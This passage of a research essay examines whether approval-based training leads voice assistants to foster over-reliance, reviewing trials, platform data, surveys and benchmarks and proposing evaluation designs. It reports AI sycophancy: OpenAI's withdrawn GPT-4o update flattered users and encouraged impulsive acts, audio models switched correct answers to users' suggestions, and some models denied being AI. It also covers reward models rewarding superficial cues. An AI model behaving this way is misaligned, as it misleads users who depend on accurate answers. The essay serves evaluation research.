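| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

These differences are small. A drop of 0.11 points is equivalent to one person in nine moving down one point while nobody else changes.

In the published analysis, all the differences between the voices and text are statistically significant except the two for contact with people. But the analysis seems to count each person five times. It lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which should be slightly fewer than the observations. Adding back the nine quantities that the model estimated gives 4,905, exactly five times 981, and the trial had five weekly survey points including the start. Repeating everyone's data five times would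 make the standard errors about 2.2 times too small. With the standard errors corrected, the engaging voice is still associated with lower dependence than text, its result for problematic use is borderline, and the other differences could easily be due to chance. A second analysis in the same paper, which allows for repeated measurements, found no significant difference between text and either voice on any outcome.

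*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and its MIT partners, stresses that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. The evidence supports this fairly well for the comparison between the two voices. The engaging group ended 0.04 points lower on dependence than the neutral group, and a rough calculation with the larger errors gives a plausible range from 0.13 lower to 0.05 higher. The engaging voice is therefore unlikely to have made the average participant much more dependent over the weeks of the study. However, the researchers took their starting measure of dependence after the first week of use, so any attachment to the engaging voice that formed within days would count as part of the starting point.

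Adjusting for time may also make the voices look better than they are, because the voices seem to have led people to spend more time on ChatGPT. The adjusted figures compare voice and text users who spent equally long on it. If each extra minute a day raised dependence by 0.03 points, the engaging group's 1.8 extra minutes would add about 0.05 points and cancel almost half of its advantage over text.

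It is uncertain whether time spent with the chatbot has any such effect. Participants who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and these associations remain significant with the corrected, larger standard errors. But participants chose how long to talk, beyond a five-minute minimum, and those who had less contact with other people at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues also report that the advantages of voice faded with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice, which was associated with less contact with people and more problematic use. Neither of those two results would remain significant with the corrected errors.

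Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the fall. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) did include a control group, and found that giving up AI for a while reduced loneliness relative to that group. The effect was largest for people who had had a ChatGPT account longest, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they normally spent on AI. This is a reason to doubt that time spent with a chatbot is enough to explain why the trial's heavier users were lonelier, although the experiment covered AI use in general rather than voice in particular.

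### Emotional dependence and reliance on facts

Someone can be emotionally dependent on an assistant without relying on its facts. One user might feel lost whenever the service is down, yet check every train time it gives her. Another might feel no attachment to it but miss his train because he never checks. The trial's questions would detect her attachment but not his over-reliance. Participants were asked, for example, whether they always needed the chatbot to be available or would feel unable to bear losing it, but nobody tested whether they followed wrong answers.

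At the end of the trial, Fang and colleagues measured trust with five questions about the chatbot's competence and reliability and five about the emotional bond. People who trusted it more tended to be more dependent on it, but this correlation doesn't show which came first. The main results don't include a comparison of trust between text and the two voices.

The voices may have changed what people asked. People with the engaging voice made more small talk and fewer factual queries than the other two groups, while the neutral-voice group more often asked for advice and explanations. This makes over-reliance in real use harder to predict, because an engaging voice might lead people to believe a larger share of an assistant's wrong answers but also to ask it fewer questions it could get wrong. A laboratory test that gives everyone the same questions would detect only the first effect.

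A later analysis of the same 981 people looked at whom they would turn to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that the share who would choose AI to discuss a personal issue rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the four weeks, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The topic of conversation made a large difference:

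| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that talking to ChatGPT about personal matters makes people more willing to do so again. That willingness is closer to reliance than a loneliness score is, because it concerns where people go for help. However, participants only stated a preference, and the answers they got may have been good. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI afterwards, but they may have shared more feelings with it.

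### Heavy voice users on ChatGPT

Most participants in the trial did little more than the required five minutes. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million real conversations to study people who choose to talk to ChatGPT a great deal. They counted someone as a heavy voice user if they were among the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day of the study. They compared these users with a random sample of other Advanced Voice Mode users.

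To protect privacy, an AI model rather than a person checked the transcripts for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Heavy users' conversations contained more of these signs. But among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most showed any given sign rarely or never, while a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, while a minority's became more emotional.

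If over-reliance is spread as unevenly as emotional involvement, an average over all users could hide it. Only about 98 people were in the trial's top tenth by time spent. The most common condition in that group was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which is probably also the closest to how heavy users talk to ChatGPT at home. OpenAI's finding that the engaging voice did no harm on average is therefore least informative about heavy users, who might matter most.

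The platform data also show that comparing voice and text users who chose their own mode can be misleading. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, where the researchers chose the mode, text conversations contained more of these signs. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Among voice conversations, those in the older Standard Voice Mode, which passed text through a chain of components, contained slightly more emotional signs than those in the speech-native mode. However, the speech-native mode was new at the time, and users may not have been used to it yet.

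Phang and colleagues also gave both groups a short survey and received 4,076 replies. On the question that came closest to measuring reliance on ChatGPT for facts, heavy voice users said they relied on it to find things out slightly less than other voice users did. Heavy users were a little more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group called it a friend. These comparisons are weak because users could ignore the survey, and it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

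The platform analysis doesn't show whether an answer was right or what the user did next. OpenAI could get somewhat closer by using the same kind of automated check to find factual questions that the assistant answered wrongly and count how often users challenged the answer or asked for a source. A user who said nothing might still have checked elsewhere, but a difference in these rates between voices that OpenAI assigned at random would be worth knowing about.

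### Surveys of people who already use assistants

Two surveys published in 2026 asked existing users about credibility and risk. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. They asked people whether they saw the AI as a tool or a social actor, whether they mainly used text or voice, and how credible they found it.

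Klein and Utz tested whether voice makes an assistant more credible by making it feel more like someone who is present, more enjoyable to use, or more intelligent. Within individual waves of the survey, these factors helped explain why seeing AI as a tool or a social actor was related to its credibility, but they did not explain any link between voice and credibility.

The researchers then tested the routes over time with a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within one person. This matters because some people may find all technology both enjoyable and credible. If enjoyment builds credibility, someone who enjoys an assistant more than usual in one wave should find it more credible than usual in the next. The researchers found no such pattern for any of the routes.

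This is modest evidence against the idea that hearing an assistant makes it seem more credible. Voice could still affect credibility by a route the researchers didn't test, and comparing text with voice is coarse because it groups flat voices with lively ones. People also chose whether to use text or voice, so a real effect could be hidden if, say, voice users were more sceptical to begin with.

KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports on a University of Kansas study by Andrew Chen's team. People who saw their voice assistant as more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more perceived less security risk and were less inclined to give it up. After accounting for enjoyment, the study found little direct link between humanlikeness and perceived risk. Chen adds that perceived risk fell faster as people became more comfortable.

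The study can't establish that a humanlike design changes how people think about risk, although the headline suggests it does. The team surveyed 277 current users and fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which the researchers specify which factor influences which. Such a model can show that the answers are consistent with humanlikeness increasing enjoyment, which in turn lowers perceived risk. The same answers might also fit the reverse path, since someone who isn't worried about an assistant can relax and enjoy it, and may then describe it more warmly. The survey would also have missed people who had already stopped using voice assistants because of the risks.

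Chen's idea of "humanlike" also includes appearance and personality as well as sound. Most importantly for the reliance claim, the risk was to users' security and privacy. A person can worry less about who is listening without becoming more likely to believe a wrong train time. The result would be more useful if Chen's team randomly assigned people to a plainer or more humanlike voice and then observed what information they gave it.

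### The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew

One real product, GPT‑4o, went wrong after OpenAI gave users' approval more weight, but the problem was in its written replies. OpenAI finished releasing the update, described earlier, on 25 April 2025. The company says it introduced the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alongside other changes meant to take better account of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data.

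Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI believed the harm came from combining them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI suspected that memory sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the update's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than expert testers' doubts. It later called the release a mistake and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

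The test with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the replies. A model that has learned to please people should do well on both. The expert testers' doubts were more useful, partly because the testers could judge the model's behaviour without being flattered by it themselves.

The episode is the best evidence from a widely used product that approval signals can contribute to a harmful change. However, OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Its account is evidence only about wording, since it reports no change in pitch, pace or warmth of tone. It also gives no count of users who acted on bad advice. The same problem could still affect voice assistants whose words come from a text model, because an update that makes the text more flattering would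 make the spoken replies more flattering too, even if the voice stayed the same.

### How OpenAI develops and tests its current voice

OpenAI has since invested more heavily in voice. It hopes speech will become the main way people use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). When the company released GPT‑Live in July, much of the progress it claimed was in timing. Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that earlier systems used a small model to predict when the user had finished speaking. The assistant cut the user off if the prediction came too early and seemed slow if it came too late. GPT‑Live listens while it speaks and doesn't need that prediction before responding.

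The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports OpenAI's finding that people preferred GPT‑Live‑1 to the previous voice mode 75.7% of the time, and preferred the smaller GPT‑Live‑1 mini to that mode 69.2% of the time. GPT‑Live can murmur "mhmm" or "got it" while someone is talking, which suggests that it has understood, whether or not it has. The figures don't show how much these sounds contributed to the preference, and people may have preferred GPT‑Live mainly because it interrupted them less.

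The "emotional reliance" score in OpenAI's safety tests of GPT‑Live doesn't cover users' reliance on the assistant for facts. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* introduced a test of that name for ChatGPT's text model, in which an AI grader checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment. An assistant could therefore get full marks while confidently telling someone the wrong dose of a medicine.

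Even for attachment, the results for GPT‑Live are hard to interpret. On prompts that OpenAI wrote and turned into speech, GPT‑Live‑1 scored 0.91, up from its predecessor's 0.72. On recordings from real users, it scored slightly but not significantly lower than its predecessor. OpenAI suggests that real conversations are more ambiguous, have a longer history and include users who keep pushing for an unsafe reply. It built the real-user test around cases that the older models had not handled ideally. This choice should, if anything, favor the new model, so the lack of improvement is more worrying than the small difference suggests.

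Before the launch, OpenAI also had people look for weaknesses in versions of GPT‑Live with no safety training. Their early findings led the company to focus on emotional reliance, sexual content and self-harm, while the model already followed its rules on voice cloning. This suggests that the model's behaviour towards emotionally attached users needed deliberate correction, although OpenAI doesn't attribute the problem to training on human approval.

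In September, OpenAI made GPT‑Live‑1 available to outside developers and gave them more control over how their voice agents speak (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). In the MIT trial, a few sentences of instructions were enough to turn one voice into a spirited companion or a formal assistant. A bank or a pharmacy could do something similar without collecting any ratings, and the safety scores that OpenAI measured in ChatGPT might not apply to the result.

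## How to test whether training has raised reliance too far

Four tests together could show whether approval training has made people rely on a voice assistant too much. They would measure which responses the reward model scores highly, how training changes the assistant, whether the assistant's tone predicts its accuracy, and what people decide after hearing it. Researchers have run parts of each test, mostly for other purposes.

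### Scoring the same words in different voices

The easiest test uses only the reward model. A developer takes, say, 200 answers, half of them right and half wrong, and records each in a plain, a warm and an assured voice. The developer sets every clip to the same loudness, trims the silence at both ends, and scores them all with the reward model. The developer then calculates the average gap in score between two deliveries of the same words and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert it into a predicted rate of preference. Calculating the gap separately for right and wrong answers is useful because a higher score for an assured voice does less harm if only right answers get it.

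*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this test on six automatic speech judges, which are AI models that score clips or pick the better of two. Developers use these judges to compare systems and can also use their verdicts as training rewards. To test emotional tone, the researchers used 800 recordings of ten people reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. They also made some clips louder and compared short sentences with richer ones that had the same meaning. Fifteen people listened to a sample of the pairs. The table shows how often the altered clip won, counting a tie as half a win. The judges' figures are averages for the five that could compare two clips.

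| Altered clip | Win rate with automatic judges | Win rate with listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% | 61% |
| Richer wording | 71% | 55% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40% | 22% |

Both the judges and the listeners favoured louder clips, although turning up the volume doesn't improve a recording. The result for happy speech is more worrying for a developer, because the judges slightly preferred it while the listeners tended to prefer neutral speech. Suppose an assistant sounds happy in half of its replies before training. At β = 0.1, training it to the theoretical optimum on a reward with the judges' average preference would raise that share to about 78%, whereas a reward that matched the listeners would cut it to about 2%. However, the listeners heard only 15 happy–neutral pairs, and Bruder and colleagues found that people liked happy-sounding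 voices, so the direction of the human preference is uncertain.

The format of the test can also affect the result. One judge gave the louder and the original clips identical scores when it heard them separately, but favoured the louder one when it heard them together. A developer should therefore test in the same format that the training will use.

A warm recording may differ from a plain one in sound quality as well as warmth, and listeners may not hear the intended difference. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, used text-to-speech to record the same user request in two emotions, then asked people which of two replies suited the recording they heard. Seven students chose the intended reply only 54% to 72% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. People did better, at about 88% to 94%, when the emotion changed partway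 through a longer conversation. If a reward model scores warm and plain clips the same, that is reassuring only if listeners can hear the difference.

Even a well-run version of this test shows only which way the reward pushes, not how far the assistant will move.

### Can automatic judges replace listeners?

Paying people to listen is slow and expensive, so developers will be tempted to use automatic judges in the other tests too. These judges are fairly good at ranking whole systems but much worse at judging single clips. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI judges ranked 13 speech systems. The best method combined separate AI verdicts on wording, sound quality and tone, and had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's preferences, where 1 would mean an identical order. But in the set-up that worked best overall, GPT‑4o's audio model correctly identified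 the faster of two clips only 55% of the time, compared with 78% for human annotators. In another check, each pair of clips was presented in both orders, and for about half of the pairs the model picked the second clip both times.

Both results can be true because errors on single clips largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, unless they tend to favour one system. That could happen when a developer compares an assistant before and after preference training, if one version is consistently louder or livelier and the judge is biased towards that quality. A judge's high correlation with people across many different systems is therefore weak evidence that it can make this comparison fairly.

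Judges can also rely on information in the prompt instead of the recording. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, gave six judges 240 acted clips covering eight emotions. The judges named the right emotion between 13% and 68% of the time from the audio alone. When the prompt also contained a deliberately wrong label, supposedly from another classifier, five of the six were right no more than 10% of the time. Most still identified a clip's language correctly when given a wrong language label, probably because that task was easy for them. So a developer shouldn't tell a judge which clip is supposed to be warm or which one came from the trained model.

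A judge's explanations don't reliably show which cues affected its choices. Huo and colleagues found that the explanations used much the same vocabulary, such as "naturalness" and "prosody", whatever the researchers had changed. One judge's explanations never mentioned loudness, although loudness affected its choices. The written assessments from Meta's Generative Speech Reward Model may therefore be a poor guide to which cue led to a score.

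Miller and colleagues found another way judges fail. Some judges recognised the user's emotion and could pick the right reply when the researchers named the emotion in text, but chose the wrong one when they had to do both at once. A judge can therefore pass a test of emotion recognition and still choose the wrong reply. A sensible compromise is to use automatic judges for a first pass, present every pair in both orders, and have people listen to a random sample. The developer can then check how often the judges agree with people on each cue, since a judge may be reliable on pauses but not on warmth.

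### Comparing the assistant before and after training

To test amplification, the developer compares the trained model with a copy saved just before preference training. Both versions answer the same few hundred questions several times each, with the same voice and instructions. Software measures pitch, pace, pauses and loudness, and counts fillers and phrases such as "I feel". Listeners who don't know which version they are hearing rate how warm and how sure it sounds. The developer then calculates how much each cue changed.

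The developer can then check this change against the reward model's scores. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, the formula predicted that a warm style would rise from 5% of replies to about 19%. If the real figure is 12%, training probably stopped short of the optimum. If it is 40%, something else is making warm replies more common. For example, warm replies might also be longer, and the reward model might give longer replies higher scores.

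Measuring the change with the reward model's own score would be a mistake. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* describes a system whose reward model was trained on recordings of experts who spoke slowly. Training led the system to stretch out its speech and insert too many pauses. The generated speech scored about 3.5 or more on the reward model, compared with 2.7 for the real recordings, which would suggest that the system had surpassed the experts. But older adults rated the over-slow speech among the worst.

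Measuring cues that nobody meant to change also helps. When Shin and colleagues added a reward for matching the original speaker's voice, the match improved, but the system sometimes kept producing sound after it had finished the text. A voice could likewise become warmer as a side effect of a reward for something else.

The main weakness of this test is that only the developer has both versions. Outsiders can compare an old product with a new one, but the developer may have changed the voice, instructions and training data in between.

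### Separating approval training from imitation and product design

Many developers first train a model to imitate recordings and then use reinforcement learning, as *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes. Comparing the model after each stage separates what it learned by imitation from what came later. But the later stage may include rewards unrelated to approval. One of the three parts of TTS-1's reward measures whether transcription software recovers the right words, and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes an automatic reward for plausible pauses. The pause reward might make that model's speech more humanlike without any listener having expressed a preference.

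A developer could isolate the effect of approval by training several copies of the same model, each on a different signal, for the same number of steps and with the same β.

| What the copy learns from | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Listeners' real choices | The full effect of preference training |
| The same pairs with winners picked at random | Changes that any further training would cause |
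| Choices by listeners who have the correct answers | How much depends on raters missing errors |
| More recordings to imitate | The effect of further imitation |

If the first copy becomes warmer and the second doesn't, listeners' preferences caused the change. The third copy tests an obvious remedy, which is to use better-informed raters. In the earlier example where warm and plain replies were equally accurate, though, even raters who caught every error barely reduced the advantage of warmth.

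Testing the effect of product design requires a different comparison, in which the model stays the same and the instructions or the voice change. Gausen and colleagues changed the instructions, without retraining the models, to test whether models admit to being AI. Most of the text models they tested almost always said they were AI when asked if they had been instructed to be a helpful assistant. The rate fell below 50% for most of them when the instruction was to be a person, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. GPT‑4o admitted to being AI more often in voice than in text, but the results for Hume's EVI, another voice model, were mixed.

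Training and instructions can also reinforce each other, so the developer should try each set of instructions on both versions of the model. Suppose listeners rate the original model's warmth at 3.0 out of 7 with neutral instructions and 4.0 with an instruction to be friendly. After preference training, the ratings are 3.5 and 5.5. Training has added half a point under neutral instructions and a point and a half under friendly ones. A developer who compared the two versions only under neutral instructions would miss most of this effect. Testing only the trained model with friendly instructions could lead the developer to attribute the whole effect to the instructions.

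### Checking whether an assured voice is more often right

Researchers can test whether training has weakened the link between a confident tone and a correct answer by asking an assistant 1,000 questions with known answers, before and after training, and having listeners rate how sure each answer sounds. To keep the words from influencing the ratings, the researchers could muffle the recordings until only the melody and rhythm remain.

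Software could make some of these measurements. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists typical signs of doubt in human speech, including a longer delay before answering, more pauses, slower speech, a rising pitch at the end, lower or less steady volume, and more variable pitch. Such signs can help software detect doubt in people. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (2011), software correctly identified the word a speaker was unsure about in 67% of cases without prosody and 91% with it.

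The results should include how often the assistant is right when it sounds sure and how often it is right when it doesn't. The first figure alone can mislead. For example, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), a study of written answers, reports that 15% of GPT‑4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for a large Llama model and 49% for a small one. But the Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was strong or weak. Their strongly worded answers were often wrong because the models were often wrong in general, and the wording didn't help readers spot the errors.

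*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that this kind of help can matter as much as accuracy. Suppose one assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions and always sounds equally sure. A user whose memory is right 70% of the time does best by following it every time, and gets 80 right. Another assistant is right on only 75, but it sounds sure on 60 of its right answers and 5 of its wrong ones. If the user follows it when it sounds sure and trusts her memory otherwise, she gets 60 + 0.7 × 35 = 84.5 right on average, which is more than she gets with the more accurate assistant.

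No published study appears to have compared vocal confidence with correctness in a voice assistant. The comparison is difficult partly because signs of doubt in people may mean something else in software. A long delay, for instance, might come from a slow connection or a web search. Asking listeners to rate how sure the assistant sounds avoids this problem, because their impression matters whatever caused it. But a user might still ignore the tone or be unable to interpret it.

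### Recording what people do with right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) is a good template for the last of the four tests, though it used text rather than voice. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI whose answers the researchers had prepared. The researchers independently varied whether the AI was right, gave an explanation and linked to sources. Explanations led people to follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources led them to follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

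To test voices, researchers could vary the delivery instead of the explanations. They would record the assistant's voice from before and after training, speaking the same right answer and the same wrong answer to each question, then play each participant one of the four recordings at random. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used the same principle for written tone, assigning hedged, neutral or confident wording regardless of whether the text contained an error. If training also changed the assistant's wording, a further comparison could let each version use its own words.

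Suppose every question has two options and the experiment gives these invented results. A user's score is the share of her final answers that are correct.

| | Plain voice | Warm voice |
|---|---|---|
| Users follow a right answer | 80% | 88% |
| Users follow a wrong answer | 40% | 55% |
| Score if the assistant is right 70% of the time | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| Score if the assistant is right 50% of the time | 70.0% | 66.5% |

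With only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. If the assistant is 70% accurate, users of the plain voice follow 80% of its right answers and reject 60% of its wrong ones, so they choose correctly 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74.0% of the time. Users of the warm voice follow many more wrong answers but still score slightly higher, because they also follow more right answers, and right answers are common. At 50% accuracy, they score lower than users of the plain voice.

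The two voices are equally good when the gain on right answers matches the loss on wrong ones. If a is the assistant's accuracy, that happens when 8a = 15(1 − a), so the break-even accuracy is 15/23, or about 65%. A warm voice might therefore help people when they ask about train timetables and harm them when they ask about engineering works, even if it influences them equally on both. The calculation assumes every mistake is equally harmful. If following a wrong answer were three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy would rise to about 85%.

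Scores alone can't show why a voice helped. People might have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they might just be following more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well people tell two things apart, separates these possibilities. Its measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(rate of following right answers) − z(rate of following wrong answers)

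Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A person who follows right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero.

- Plain voice: d′ = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095
- Warm voice: d′ = 1.175 − 0.126 = 1.049

Discrimination has barely changed, from about 1.10 to 1.05. Researchers measure willingness to follow by averaging the two z values and reversing the sign. This measure, called the response bias, goes from −0.29 to −0.65, and a more negative number means that people are readier to follow whatever they hear. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same two measures to AI advice and concludes, as the table suggests, that taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the user and can hurt when it is less accurate.

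Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found this pattern with a different cue. They had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that used photos and specifications. Some participants could see the AI's conclusion from each source. This didn't make errors easier to spot, but when the two conclusions agreed, people who could see this followed the advice more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not.

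The experiment also needs a group that answers without the assistant. Suppose people answering alone get 60% of the questions right. They would choose the wrong option 40% of the time, which is as often as users of the plain voice chose it when the assistant recommended it. If we assume that nobody abandons an answer the assistant agrees with, the plain voice led no one to give up a right answer. The warm voice did so in a quarter of the cases where the user would have been right and the assistant was wrong. It also corrected 70% of users' own mistakes when the assistant was right, compared with 50% for the plain voice. Asking for an answer before and after the advice, as the self-diagnosis experiment did, would measure these changes directly, but people who have already given an answer may be less willing to change it.

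### How many decisions the experiment needs

Researchers need about 170 independent trials per voice in which the assistant is wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in how often people follow wrong answers, at the usual 5% significance level. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, participants have to make nearly 570 decisions per voice to produce that many trials.

In practice, 170 wrong-answer trials per voice are too few, because researchers usually ask each participant several questions. Some people follow almost every answer and others almost none, so ten decisions by one person are less informative than one decision each by ten people. A common correction multiplies the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With ten wrong answers per person and a correlation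 of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each voice needs about 480 wrong-answer trials from 48 people. If each person's decisions were independent, 17 people would be enough.

Having everyone hear both voices reduces this problem, since a trusting person will be trusting with both, but participants may then guess what the experiment is about. Using 40 different questions is also better than repeating the same four, because a few of the wrong answers may fool nearly everybody.

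It is harder to detect a change in discrimination, which is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. With 170 right-answer and 170 wrong-answer trials per voice, all independent, the invented results would give a fall in d′, the measure of discrimination, of 0.05 with a margin of error of about 0.42. The researchers could be fairly confident that people followed more wrong answers, but they couldn't rule out a substantial change in discrimination.

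Calculating d′ for each participant also fails when someone follows all ten right answers, because the rate is then 100% and z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

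Researchers could save money by making half of the answers wrong, measuring how often users follow right and wrong answers, and using those rates to calculate users' scores for an assistant of any accuracy. But participants may notice how unreliable the assistant is and stop following it, so the rates would no longer apply to a more accurate assistant. Withholding feedback until the end would help, and is realistic for many questions people ask at home. Paying participants for correct answers would give them a reason to think, although no bonus can reproduce the stakes of a real medical decision. Even a careful experiment covers only one set of questions and a short period of use, so a developer would want to repeat it with people who have used the assistant for several weeks.

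### What existing benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks measure humanlike behaviour, but most cover only text. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, in which one AI model plays a user and talks to the model under test for five turns. Other models check the replies for behaviours such as claiming emotions or a personal history, or validating the user's feelings. In an experiment with 1,101 people, those who talked to a version with more of these behaviours saw it as more human. For most of the behaviours, more than half of first appearances came after the opening turn, so a before-and-after test that used only single questions could miss much of the change.

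AnthroBench deliberately excludes voice, and its successors also test only text. *Beyond Small Talk* (October 2026) used new AI judges to score replies for 13 of AnthroBench's 14 behaviours. It scored replies from human supporters in the same way, which gives a baseline for how much empathy a person would show. *AnthroDial* (2026) scores how well models play human characters, so it would reward human-like behaviour that AnthroBench only counts.

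Speech benchmarks have the opposite limitation, because they test delivery but not whether it misleads anyone. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 100 vocal features, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. In the part that resembles ordinary conversation, the criteria are relevance, fluency and fitting tone, so an assistant could do well while giving a wrong answer. Sounding human is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between how often speech systems passed as human and how well they reasoned.

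*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) presents SYAUDIO, the benchmark closest to the question of misleading answers. It is designed to measure sycophancy in models that take in audio. A model answers a question, and the user then expresses doubt or suggests a different answer. In one variant, the misleading suggestion comes with the question. The main score is the percentage of initially correct answers that the model changes. The paper compares text and speech using arithmetic problems and moral scenarios, and averages the results over three families of models.

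| Question | User's misleading cue | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 14.05% |
| Text | Audio | 18.44% |
| Audio | Text | 18.52% |
| Audio | Audio | 41.51% |

One older model, Qwen2-Audio, raises the average because it changed 80% of its right answers when everything was spoken. Without it, the rate still rises from about 4% in text to 22% in full audio. Some of that increase may come from models mishearing or forgetting what was said, rather than agreeing with the user, because the score counts any change of answer. In most of the cases the researchers checked, however, the model switched mainly to the answer the user had suggested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

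SYAUDIO measures how often an assistant defers to users, not whether users rely on it too much. Both could easily happen together. For example, a traveller who wrongly remembers that the last train leaves at 11:40 might ask the assistant to confirm it. If the assistant agrees, how it sounds could affect whether she checks the timetable. Researchers could include such cases in the decision experiment by first asking participants what they believe, then having each voice either confirm or correct their mistakes.
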